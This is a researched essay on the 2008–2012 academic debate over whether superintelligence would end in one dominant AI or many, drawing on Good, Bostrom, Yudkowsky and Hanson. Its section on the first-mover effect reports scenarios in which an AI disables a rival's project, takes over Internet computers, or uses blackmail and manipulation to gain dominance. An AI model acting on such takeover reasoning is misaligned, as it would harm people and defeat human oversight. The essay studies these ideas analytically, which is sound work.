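# One dominant AI or many: how academic writing on superintelligence treated the question, 2008 to 2012

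## The question and its terms before 2008

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, usually artificial, whose intelligence is far above that of any human. Most writing on the subject has asked whether such a system is possible, how soon it might arrive and whether people could control it. Another question is whether one system would dominate or many would coexist. One system might get so far ahead of everything else that its goals settle what happens next. Or millions of AIs and software copies of human brains might trade, compete and bargain with one another, much as people and firms do now.

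If one AI system decides everything, its goals matter more than almost anything else, and its builders may get only one chance to choose them. If there are many systems, wages, property, law and the balance of power also matter, and no one builder's choices determine the outcome. Between 2008 and 2012 the subject moved into journals and academic books, where writers often assumed one picture or the other without arguing for it. They took most of their vocabulary, and some of their assumptions, from earlier work.

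### Good's intelligence explosion

Nearly all of this writing starts from an argument that the British statistician Irving John Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

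Good's proviso concerns a single machine, the first. He remarked that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and that he could not guess on what principles. He may have focused on the first partly because of the kind of machine he had in mind, a huge artificial neural network with a multimillion-dollar computer attached. He estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. Building a second machine on that scale would be a major expense. A writer who thinks of the machine as a program, which costs almost nothing to copy, will find it much harder to avoid asking how many there will be.

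The argument also leaves open whether the result would be one machine or many. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Either route serves his argument, since both raise intelligence. But designing successors leaves the older machines in existence, possibly with goals of their own, while a machine that improves itself is still one machine.

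Other early accounts described more than one machine. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people would hand "machines" all the problems of science and technology, and that whether utopia or extermination followed would depend on how the machines handled the matter. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes in a footnote to *The Singularity* that in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers.

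### Superintelligence, brain emulation and takeoff

"Superintelligence" replaced Good's term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He left open what it would run on, and an ensemble of networked computers could qualify. Companies and the scientific community could not. Although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. A thousand linked computers might therefore count as one superintelligence, but it is not always obvious where one system ends and the next begins, which complicates a debate about how many there will be.

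Brain emulation is a different route to machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish emulation, which reproduces the internal chain of causes at some suitable level of detail, from simulation, which reproduces outward results. Their working hypothesis is that engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces thought as a whole, if they had a complete record of its parts and connections and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

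An emulation (older texts call it an "upload") is therefore not superintelligent at first. It thinks as the scanned person did, perhaps faster. It matters here because anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies at once. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit formerly called the Singularity Institute, describes a scenario in which hundreds or millions of copies work on separate problems in parallel. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense, though the 2007 workshop behind their report deliberately excluded social and economic consequences.

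Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human level to superintelligence. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* describes a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades, and lists brain emulation among the routes to it. A "hard" takeoff is far quicker. The term "hard takeoff" was already in use in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* discussed how to build an AI so that a hard takeoff would not automatically be catastrophic if it started suddenly. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals are beneficial and stay so as it improves itself.

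Writers tended to link the speed of takeoff to the number of systems. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, described a transition that might be "abrupt and singular, or more gradual and multi-polar". A three-month lead matters far more if takeoff lasts a week than if it lasts twenty years. But speed alone does not determine the number of systems. A fast takeoff could start in several places at once if it depended on a widely known discovery, and a slow one could still end with a single winner. The number also depends largely on whether the rapid improvement happens inside one project or across the whole economy, which became the main point of dispute in 2008.

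### The singleton

The usual word for the outcome in which one party ends up in charge is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a note that a philosophy journal printed the following year, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. Bostrom uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

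A singleton could be a superintelligent AI, if no other entity were able to threaten it or thwart its plans, but it could also be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also applied the term to things that are not single entities in the everyday sense. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an "agency", and so as a singleton. A moral code could also be a singleton. For example, a code might require its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents had adopted it and could check on one another, the rest would have a selfish reason to join, and the code might end up governing everyone without a ruler.

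A singleton can contain any number of independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. Yudkowsky had earlier described such an arrangement with one AI at the top, which he called a Sysop. This friendly superintelligence would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Inhabitants could ask the Sysop for anything they liked, except to kill each other or take more than their share of resources.

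According to Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, for instance by stopping an arms race that every side would prefer not to run. The drawback is that if a singleton turns out badly, there is no alternative to fall back on. A badly governed state today may lose its people to emigration, fall behind its neighbours and copy them, or suffer invasion. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to put it under such pressure, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He pointed to the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and to the possibility that some agency would gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up.

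### Competition among digital minds

The reason to want a singleton despite its risks comes from a paper Bostrom had published shortly before, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In it, he asked what would happen if digital minds competed with nobody in charge. He described possible outcomes, without predicting them, to challenge the belief that evolution would keep producing valuable things because it had gone well so far.

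The argument depends on how quickly uploads could be copied. People today are richer than their ancestors because the economy has long grown faster than the population, but only because humans reproduce slowly and mostly do not want as many children as they could support. Uploads would be free of the biological limit. A copy takes moments to make and is an adult from the start, so their numbers could double in days or less. Some people would surely copy themselves as often as they could, and after a while most uploads would descend from those people. Economic growth could not keep up, because an unchecked population grows exponentially and even expansion into space at the speed of light adds resources only as a power of time (Bostrom writes t²). Unless someone limits reproduction, average income falls towards subsistence, and a guaranteed minimum income for every new copy would bankrupt whoever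 offered it.

When incomes are at subsistence level, any habit that earns nothing becomes a handicap. Bostrom described two possible outcomes. In the first, uploads start paying specialist firms to perform their mental functions, beginning with arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to rivals that outsource it. The result might be a rich and technically advanced society of specialised modules in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but selection leaves them time only for repetitive labour, and none for love, games, art or conversation.

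Bostrom considered several hopeful replies. One was that play and music might survive as signals, since humans and peacocks both advertise their quality through extravagant displays. He doubted this because much display in nature serves sexual selection, which uploads would not need, and because an auditor could certify uploads' abilities more efficiently. Another was that minds that value more than output, which he called eudaemonic agents, might live off their own property. But more productive agents might take that property by force or by lobbying, and would in any case be the first to claim anything still unowned.

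A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the eudaemonic agents, but this would make its territory less productive. Rival powers without such a policy would outgrow it, and the selection it had suppressed at home would resume between powers. Only a singleton would avoid this problem, because it has no rivals.

This reasoning seems right as far as it goes, but the conclusion that only a singleton could control evolution is less dramatic than it sounds, because it is partly true by definition. Bostrom's definition includes a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that enforces itself, so any arrangement that reliably held competition in check everywhere would count as a singleton. The more substantive claim is that a power that protects its eudaemonic citizens on its own will put itself at a disadvantage. The size and timing of that disadvantage depend on how fast its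 competitors can grow and whether they can seize what others own. Bostrom added that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and that the long-run case for one does not settle what to do now.

### Number, concert and dependence

The competing uploads described in 2004 did not have to be superintelligent, and none was malicious, yet having many systems rather than one did not make their world safe. This goes against a common intuition, which probably persists because the phrase "one or many" covers three separate questions: how many advanced systems there are, whether they act together, and whether any of them depends on humans for anything.

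A million copies of one AI with the same goal are separate programs, but anyone dealing with them faces something closer to a single party, since no copy can be played off against another. Yudkowsky called the general condition "unity of will". It would be perfect among minds with identical knowledge, goals and ways of thinking, and he expected it to survive small differences in what each mind had seen. When the survey papers of 2010 to 2012 discussed groups of copies with shared goals, they had to take a position on whether the copies would stay that close after years of separate work.

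Acting in concert does not require shared goals, either. A democratic world republic would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition even if its billions of citizens disagreed about nearly everything, because they would still live under one final authority.

Whether machines depend on humans is also a separate question from how many machines there are. A single superintelligence running on rented computers in its first week would need people to keep the power on and make replacement chips, so they would have something to bargain with. A large population of fiercely competing machines would need nothing from humans if it ran its own mines, factories and power stations. Good had seen this possibility when he wrote that the human race might become redundant.

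These matters are easy to confuse. MIRI's FAQ, for example, warns that once one superintelligence exists, other laboratories will be only weeks or decades from building a second, a third and a fourth. This claim concerns the number of superintelligences, and it is a fair argument against relying on confining a single system. The FAQ also predicts that a superintelligence would tend to take over the energy and materials on which human life depends. That claim concerns what a superintelligence would need from people and what it would leave them. Neither claim settles whether four superintelligences would restrain each other or divide the resources among themselves.

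### Where the debate took place

Academic philosophers and AI researchers had written little about superintelligence. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that Good's article went largely unappreciated when it appeared, and that later discussion took place mainly on internet forums, in popular media and books, and at Singularity Institute workshops. He wrote his own article, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, partly to bring the subject to philosophers and scientists.

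The literature of those years includes journal articles such as Chalmers's, chapters in edited volumes, and reports that institutes published themselves. The 2004 paper on evolution first appeared in an edited collection, *Death and Anti-Death*. The institute reports include Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues set out the Singularity Institute's case, again starting from Good.

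Some blog posts belong with these papers, because the papers cite them and because they contain arguments the authors made nowhere else. Chalmers cites several of Yudkowsky's web texts, including one from 1996 that Yudkowsky had since marked obsolete. The most relevant posts come from an exchange between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who had been writing about the economics of uploads since 1994. The institute later collected their posts, including Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff" and Hanson's "Shared AI Wins", in a book.

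## 2008: one self-improving machine or a growing economy of machines

Before Yudkowsky and Hanson began their exchange of blog posts in November 2008, each had published his view of how machine intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky, in an academic book on global catastrophes, wrote mostly about the first AI able to improve itself. Hanson, in a magazine for engineers, wrote about an economy with billions of machine workers. Both expected change far faster than anything in recorded history, but they disagreed about whether it would happen inside a single project or across the whole economy.

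### Why Yudkowsky expected sharp jumps

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) is a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. A draft was ready by August 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006), and its acknowledgements include Hanson, so the two had been reading each other for some time before they argued in public.

The chapter adopts Good's idea that a smarter machine would be better at making smarter machines, and adds an explanation of why nothing so far has worked that way. People learn, practise and pass on discoveries, some of which help them make others, but their brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. Natural selection has likewise produced more and more complicated organisms without much changing how selection works. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be changing the system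 that produces the improvements, which people and evolution have left largely unchanged.

Yudkowsky retells the story of the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, to show how a slow build-up can end in a jump. Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in layers. A reaction dies out if k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another, is below 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. Layer 57 added little material to the pile. The crew finished it one evening, and the next afternoon the pile sustained a reaction for the first time.

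Self-improvement might have a threshold of the same kind. Yudkowsky compares an AI in which each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements with one in which it leads to 1.0006. In the first, one improvement sets off an average chain of about 1,700 before the process stops, while in the second the chain keeps growing, doubling roughly every 1,150 rounds.

This shows that results can jump without a jump in effort, but not that k would stay above 1 for an AI, which might make the easy improvements to itself first and find the rest much harder. Yudkowsky had no measurements, and wrote that he could not make a precise calculation from a confirmed theory.

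Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump in ability. Human ancestors went from caves to skyscrapers while selection pressure on them stayed roughly steady and their brains grew only moderately. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, so small changes in a mind can evidently make a large difference to what it can do. A promising demonstration might also attract enough money to buy a project a thousand times as much computing power. And some of the jump might be a matter of perception. Yudkowsky puts a village idiot and Einstein, whom people think of as far apart, inside a small dot on a scale that starts with amoebas. An AI climbing that scale at a steady pace would seem stupid for a long time and then pass the whole human range in a month or so.

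An AI that suddenly became more intelligent might not gain power as quickly, because it might still have to wait for people to do physical work. Yudkowsky argued that it would spend its thinking time looking for the quickest way to get fast physical tools of its own. He calculated that physics permits a mind to run a million times as fast as a brain, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. His example of such tools was molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He imagined an AI developing it with made-to-order proteins about a week after learning to predict how proteins fold. He presented this as one route he happened to have thought of. The rest of the argument depends only on some such route existing and taking days or weeks rather than decades.

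### The advantage of being first

Yudkowsky inferred from this what he called a first-mover effect. If it holds, the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some key threshold. He wrote that this assumes an unfriendly AI that crossed the threshold first could wipe out humanity, and that a Friendly one could stop hostile AIs from appearing or doing harm, or keep people safe in some other way.

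He gives three examples of how this might happen. In the first, an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, and serious projects are so few that no other reaches it before the AI can overcome all opposition. In the second, two AIs are almost level, but one solves protein folding three days before its rival and reaches nanotechnology six hours before, then uses its new tools to shut down the rival's work. In the third, an AI takes over the computers on the Internet, keeps other AIs off them, and ends competing projects by economic domination, blackmail or manipulation.

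The AI that wins by six hours is the most interesting of these cases for the question of one AI or many. It is hardly more capable than its rival, so its win isn't explained by the speed of its growth or the size of its lead. It wins because attack beats defence at that point and it chooses to attack. If either condition were different, the same race would leave two powerful AIs. Yudkowsky's precedent is the human species, which crossed thresholds slightly ahead of its nearest relatives and ended up with all the technology. This took far longer than six hours, but it is a good precedent for a small head start turning into total dominance.

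He considered a world of many AIs only in passing, while discussing what he calls g-factor metaphors, which picture an AI as an unusually clever person. The name comes from g, psychologists' measure of how people differ in intelligence. On that picture, he wrote, many AIs would be like another nation, and humans might lose a war with it or find that it dominated the economy and was steering the future towards goals nobody would think worthwhile. So he didn't think that having many AIs would protect humans. He doubted, though, that AI would cross the whole gap from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at the level of a human genius.

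### Strategies for everyone, for most people and for one project

The chapter then sorts ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature or a research field. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to do a particular job. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies impossible and majoritarian ones sometimes workable, given decades and some luck. He usually preferred local ones, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than changing politics worldwide.

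How many projects must produce Friendly AI depends on what individual AIs can do to each other and to people. If the first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a mostly Friendly population of AIs can contain the few unfriendly ones, a majority is enough. Researchers can copy each other's successes, and the law can punish those whose AIs cause damage. If a single Friendly AI, working with human institutions, could hold off any number of hostile ones, one good project would be enough, even if it did not come first.

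If there is a first-mover effect, one good project is still enough, but it must succeed on the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky called this the difficult local scenario and planned for it.

He also described a scenario he thought hopeless, in which a single AI can destroy humanity whatever the Friendly ones do, and no AI is strong enough to stop people from building more. Everyone would then have to get it right every time, which he compared to dealing cards from a deck and hoping the ace of clubs never turns up. He considered this scenario unlikely. Its danger comes from having many AIs.

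According to Yudkowsky, whether one defector can cause a global catastrophe is a natural feature of the design space, which people can no more choose than the speed of light. That seems too strong, because how much harm one AI can do depends partly on how well everyone else has guarded their computers and laboratories, and people decide how much to spend on that.

He also argued that planning for the difficult scenario was the cautious choice. An AI that stays Friendly through sudden growth will probably stay Friendly through slow growth, just as a bridge that can carry trucks can carry cars, but a plan designed for slow growth may fail completely if growth is sudden. If no sudden growth came, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly. The argument is convincing as engineering but less so as a guide to how projects should behave. A team that believes the first AI will settle everything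 has reason to hurry and keep its results to itself, and neither habit helps if there turn out to be many AIs.

### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in an IEEE Spectrum special report in June 2008, starts from the history of economic growth and says little about the nature of intelligence. Over about two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from some 10,000 early ancestors to about 4 million modern humans, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. After some people took up farming about 10,000 years ago, their numbers doubled about every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast. Industry cut the doubling time of world output to about 15 years, 60 times as fast as under farming. Each of these changes took less time than the previous economy took to double.

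Hanson inferred that another such change was possible and that, if it resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break from trend, and might grow a millionfold in the following two years. He also noticed that the hunting economy had doubled nine times, farming seven times and industry ten times so far, which suggested that the next change might be overdue.

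The article puts the new doubling time at "somewhere from a week to a month", but its own figures give roughly three weeks to three months. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about 22 days, and divided by 60 it is about 91 days. Hanson probably had a shorter starting point in mind. *Phase Shifts*, a blog commentary on his earlier work, reports that he expected the industrial economy to settle at one doubling every six years. Starting from six years, the same factors give about nine days and five weeks. The article's date for the transition is also too early. Hanson compared industry with an earlier era of growth in animal brains, which doubled 16 times, and arrived at a transition by around 2075, but six more doublings at 15 years each would take until about 2098.

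Even on the corrected figures, the economy would double several times a year. The larger worry is that the forecast predicts a third transition from only two earlier ones, and the estimates for the hunting era are rough. Hanson knew this. He wrote on his blog that the published opening, in which he "expects" an upheaval more dramatic than the coming of farming or industry, was bolder than the last draft he had sent, which said that an equally dramatic one "may" come. In the debate that November, he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

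Hanson thought that only something that affected the whole economy could cause such a change. Even radical nanotechnology, he wrote, would only make capital for manufacturing very cheap, and that was less than 10 per cent of American output. Yudkowsky had treated the same technology as enough to decide the future of the solar system. Hanson judged a technology by how much of the world's costs it would remove, while Yudkowsky judged it by what its only owner could do to everybody else. Both can be right about nanotechnology, but Hanson's approach assumes that the technology goes on sale.

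### Machine workers by the billion

Hanson thought human labour was the economy's main shortage, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Machines able to do most mental work would remove that shortage. He thought emulated brains were the most likely way to get such machines within a century. The first might cost many billions of dollars, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less.

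Growth would speed up for three reasons. A factory can produce a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so once most workers are computers, the cost of workers falls at that rate too. A larger, faster economy would also put more effort into improving computers. The machines would only have to be able to do the work and be very numerous, even if they never became more intelligent than people. Hanson thought some would live in simulated surroundings and others might have bodies a few millimetres tall, in which case many billions could fit into the volume of one skyscraper.

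The economist Arnold Kling (2008) doubted the premise that a brain emulator was possible. He argued that a brain depends on all the physical experience of its body, so an emulator that had never learned to catch a baseball in his body could not direct that body to catch one. One of his readers replied that the emulator would copy the pattern of a brain that had lived in the body, which seems right if the scan is good enough. Kling found the growth rate easier to accept. He explained to another reader that monthly doubling means producing twice as much real stuff every month, and added that recent growth would have looked ridiculous to someone in 1500.

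Earlier in the article, Hanson used ordinary machines to explain why he expected growth to be widely shared. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one usually makes the tractor only slightly better. Most small improvements come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. Large systems with many parts therefore tend to improve smoothly, and the world economy, which has the most parts of all, should improve most smoothly. Hanson wrote that "a few" people thought one machine might make a series of breakthroughs by itself, unnoticed, within a week, and then take over the world. He did not expect this to happen any time soon.

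Yet Hanson's own examples fit this argument imperfectly. Farming began with a small minority, whose communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of the world's population. If economies always improved smoothly and everywhere at once, history would not divide into distinct eras. Hanson answers that a very few innovations are exceptions. It then matters whether a group that has one of these innovations early can keep it to itself.

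Hanson's machine economy would also have little diversity for its size. Investors would pay to scan and copy only the most productive people. If those turned out to be the docile ones, a handful of people might have trillions of copies each, and these copies would make up most of the machine population. Hanson presented this as a winner-take-all effect in the labour market. He didn't ask whether a trillion copies of one person might act as a single agent in politics.

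### The November debate: local or global growth

After reading the whole *Spectrum* issue, Hanson complained that opponents on this subject rarely engaged with one another. He and Yudkowsky began debating it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 12 November. The posts make up most of the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement by an AI.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It asks a venture capitalist for millions to keep improving them in private. It plans to sell almost nothing until its costs are low enough to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

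Hanson then described Douglas Engelbart, who he thought had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team produced the mouse, a working hypertext system and video conferencing, and showed them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. The team understood much of what was coming years before nearly everyone else, and if any small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world by building tools for making tools, this one seemed likely to. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have saved it, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool's plan is not credible, anyone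 should believe the same plan with an AI in place of the company.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart was the wrong comparison. He asked how Engelbart differed from two earlier successful takeovers of the world. His examples were the arrival of human brains and the first molecule able to copy itself, not farming or industry. He devoted a whole post to the molecule, arguing that it mattered because some copies contained errors, some errors worked better, and the search for improvements could build on its own results. Its weight was irrelevant, since any mountain on the early Earth weighed more than all its copies together. If a few dozen modern cells replaced all the tons of early life, he wrote, they would make up the lost mass in a handful of doublings.

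Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's team lacked recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor turns what it produces into resources or new designs for itself. The team made better tools, but the people using them had the same brains as before, whereas a team of AIs could improve the minds doing the inventing. Hanson said he was not sure he understood the concept and did not see why AIs should gain more from past successes than a human team with good tools.

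Hanson had meanwhile listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Early winners gain more if winning once makes it easier to win again, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if some valuable resource is easy to seize. The gap shrinks if firms buy from one another, because the winner's suppliers then profit too. It also shrinks if information leaks, if common standards make the leaked information usable, and if enough specialised niches exist for many competitors to survive. The list originally had friendliness in its title, and Yudkowsky objected that it should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff", since a mind can be stronger than all others without wishing anyone harm. He otherwise accepted every factor and added some of his own. He argued that competitors with very different designs would have more trouble using leaked information,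 and that AI projects with different values would be less willing to share than Engelbart had been with his fellow scientists.

By this point they agreed on more than their tone suggests. Hanson accepted that the first living things had eliminated every trace of any alternative. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely, mainly because information had come to leak more easily, and he expected that to continue. The dispute was therefore about which precedent AI resembles. Chimpanzees could not copy the human brain because the improvement was in human genes, but hunters could copy farmers by watching them and planting crops. An AI's improvements are software, which is easier to copy than either for anyone who can obtain and run it. So growth would stay local only if secrecy or incompatible design prevented copying.

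Yudkowsky also distrusted Hanson's method. Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, depends on human engineers who think at human speed. If minds a million times as fast replaced them, he argued, there would be no reason for the old trend to hold. He thought it better in such cases to reason about the causes and settle for a rough conclusion, such as that progress will speed up. He would be "downright indignant" if it didn't. Hanson replied that economists had tested their abstractions on many different events, while Yudkowsky had worked out his own and few others had adopted them, so Yudkowsky had to show that they supported his conclusions.

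Faster engineers would almost certainly mean faster progress, but this gives little reason to expect *local* growth, because the engineers could work for thousands of different firms, as they do in Hanson's article. For growth to stay inside one project, the project must also need very little from outside. Yudkowsky made this claim directly near the end of the exchange, in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He wrote that a well-designed mind would do more than a human with less data and less computing, so a small group of programmers and, later, a large pool of electronic data would give it enough input. Hanson's view that progress comes from thousands of small insights contradicts this, and neither of them could test the claim in 2008.

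Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly.

### What a six-month lead is worth

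The growth rate matters so much to this dispute because it determines how large an advantage a lead in time gives. If one project is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same constant rate, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable, where L is the lead and D is the time capability takes to double.

| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Leader ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
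| 15 years | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |
| 22 days | 8.3 | about 320 |
| 1 week | 26 | about 67 million |

At the growth rate of today's economy, a six-month lead is barely noticeable. If doubling takes between three weeks and three months, the corrected range for Hanson's next era, the same lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of between 4 and about 320. With weekly doubling, the gap is so large that the two projects are hardly competing, although the follower will still reach the leader's present level in six months.

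A leader can be far ahead of its nearest rival and still be weaker than everybody else combined. Suppose a leader starts out producing a millionth of what the rest of the world produces, with its nearest rival six months behind, and assume for simplicity that the rest of the world stands still. The leader needs 20 doublings to match the rest of the world. If a doubling takes a month, that is 20 months, and by then the rival has also grown enormously and is a 64th of the leader's size. If a doubling takes a week, the leader matches the rest of the world in 20 weeks, before the rival has reached the leader's starting point.

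Even with weekly doubling, the six-hour lead in Yudkowsky's race gives the leader an advantage of only about 2.5 per cent. That lead does not decide the race unless the leader can use the six hours to disable its rival.

These figures hold only if nothing leaks from the leader to the follower and the two do not trade, and Hanson denied this. If the follower can copy each of the leader's improvements after a month, it is never effectively more than a month behind. That reduces the advantage from 64 to 2 with monthly doubling, and from 67 million to about 20 with weekly doubling. Trade also limits the lead, because a project that buys its chips, data and software from specialists can grow only as fast as they can supply it, and they can sell to the follower as well.

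Leaks therefore keep competitors close together only if they speed up along with growth. In the economy of 2008, information spread as employees changed jobs and engineers took apart each other's products, which could take months or years. Hanson's machine workers might do the same things much faster, since they would think faster and live in the same accelerated economy. If an AI improved itself in one laboratory while the people around it worked at their usual speed, they would have very little time to copy anything.

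## 2008 to 2010: populations of emulated brains

Hanson's scenario had billions of machine workers because they were copies of people. It is easier to imagine an AI built from scratch repeatedly redesigning itself until it has left everyone else behind than to imagine an emulation doing so. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) compared emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of computer without necessarily understanding how it works. The owner of a ported program can run it faster or run more copies of it, but will find it hard to improve.

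If emulations behave much as people do, economists can also reason about their wages and debts with the tools they already have. This likeness to people appealed to Chalmers too, who in 2010 expressed a preference for AI based on human brains. Commenting on *Emulations Go Foom*, one of Hanson's posts from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky called a world of such emulations "just more of the same but faster", and not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. But he added that anyone able to make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade the emulations' minds.

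### Wages and the price of computers

In *The economics of brain emulations*, a short chapter from 2008, Hanson (2009) complained that technologists foresee a machine in some detail and then predict its social effects from amateur intuitions. His own analysis went back to the 1994 essay, which follows the choices of one emulated contract lawyer.

Suppose an emulated lawyer has no particular wish for more people like herself, but somebody offers to pay for a copy. The copy would have to start without her job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if it could earn enough to make its life worth living. If lawyers' pay is well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a sponsor, because it can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until pay has fallen to her minimum.

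Even if most emulated lawyers refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing ones could supply the whole market. As long as there were too many of them to conspire, pay would fall to about the lowest that any of them would accept, and copies of whoever accepted it would make up a large share of all contract lawyers. In trades where no emulation had any training, lenders could pay for a copy to learn the work.

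The lowest possible wage is the cost of running a copy. Suppose a million human lawyers earn $60,000 a year each, and their clients will keep spending the same $60 billion a year however cheap lawyers become. Copies become available when running one costs $50,000 a year, and that cost then falls tenfold every 5.6 years, the middle estimate of the trend in computer prices in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap.

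| Years after the first copies | Yearly cost of a copy, and so the wage | Lawyers that $60 billion pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2.8 | $15,800 | 3.8 million |
| 5.6 | $5,000 | 12 million |
| 11.2 | $500 | 120 million |

A human lawyer who needs $15,000 a year to live could not keep practicing for much more than three years. Clients would get far more legal work for their money. The copies would spend all their pay on computing, so the $60 billion would go to whoever owned the computers or had made the loans. If factories could not build computers fast enough, the copies would also bid up the rent on existing ones, and their owners would earn even more.

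Wages might rise before they fell, according to a growth model that Hanson built in 1998 and summarised in *The Economics of Science Fiction*. In the model, computers at first do only the few jobs that suit them best and make human workers more productive. Wages start falling as fast as computer prices only when computers can do most jobs.

Hanson nevertheless thought that nearly everyone could gain, since total wealth would grow. Someone with shares in firms that lent to emulations could stop working and keep getting richer. Hanson advised people to diversify their assets, and politicians to tax emulations and copying instead of banning them. This approach works for people who own something besides their ability to work, or whose government compensates them. He admitted that political systems often fail to arrange such deals even when everyone would benefit.

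Falling wages would also change what the typical emulation was like. Lenders would look for capable people who valued life even when it was hard or short, and who didn't much mind being one of many copies. A copy that took a risky job and failed would run out of money and lose its computer. Most people would call that death, but others might think it hardly worse than drinking too much and forgetting a party, and Hanson expected their attitude to prevail.

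He didn't expect these masses of poor workers to seize their creditors' property. He wrote that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but they have tall friends and know that another group might be next. He advised letting emulations live, work and trade among ordinary people, since segregated groups tend to be the ones that revolt. He also thought that delaying emulation would increase inequality, because the cheaper computers were when it arrived, the faster copies of the first few dozen people scanned could fill almost every job.

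### How much warning the roadmap promised

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even a small probability of such large social effects deserved study. They also considered how much warning there would be before emulation arrived. Emulation needs scanners that can record a brain, methods for turning the scans into a model, and computers that can run it. These would probably not all be ready at once, so the amount of warning would depend on which of the three came last.

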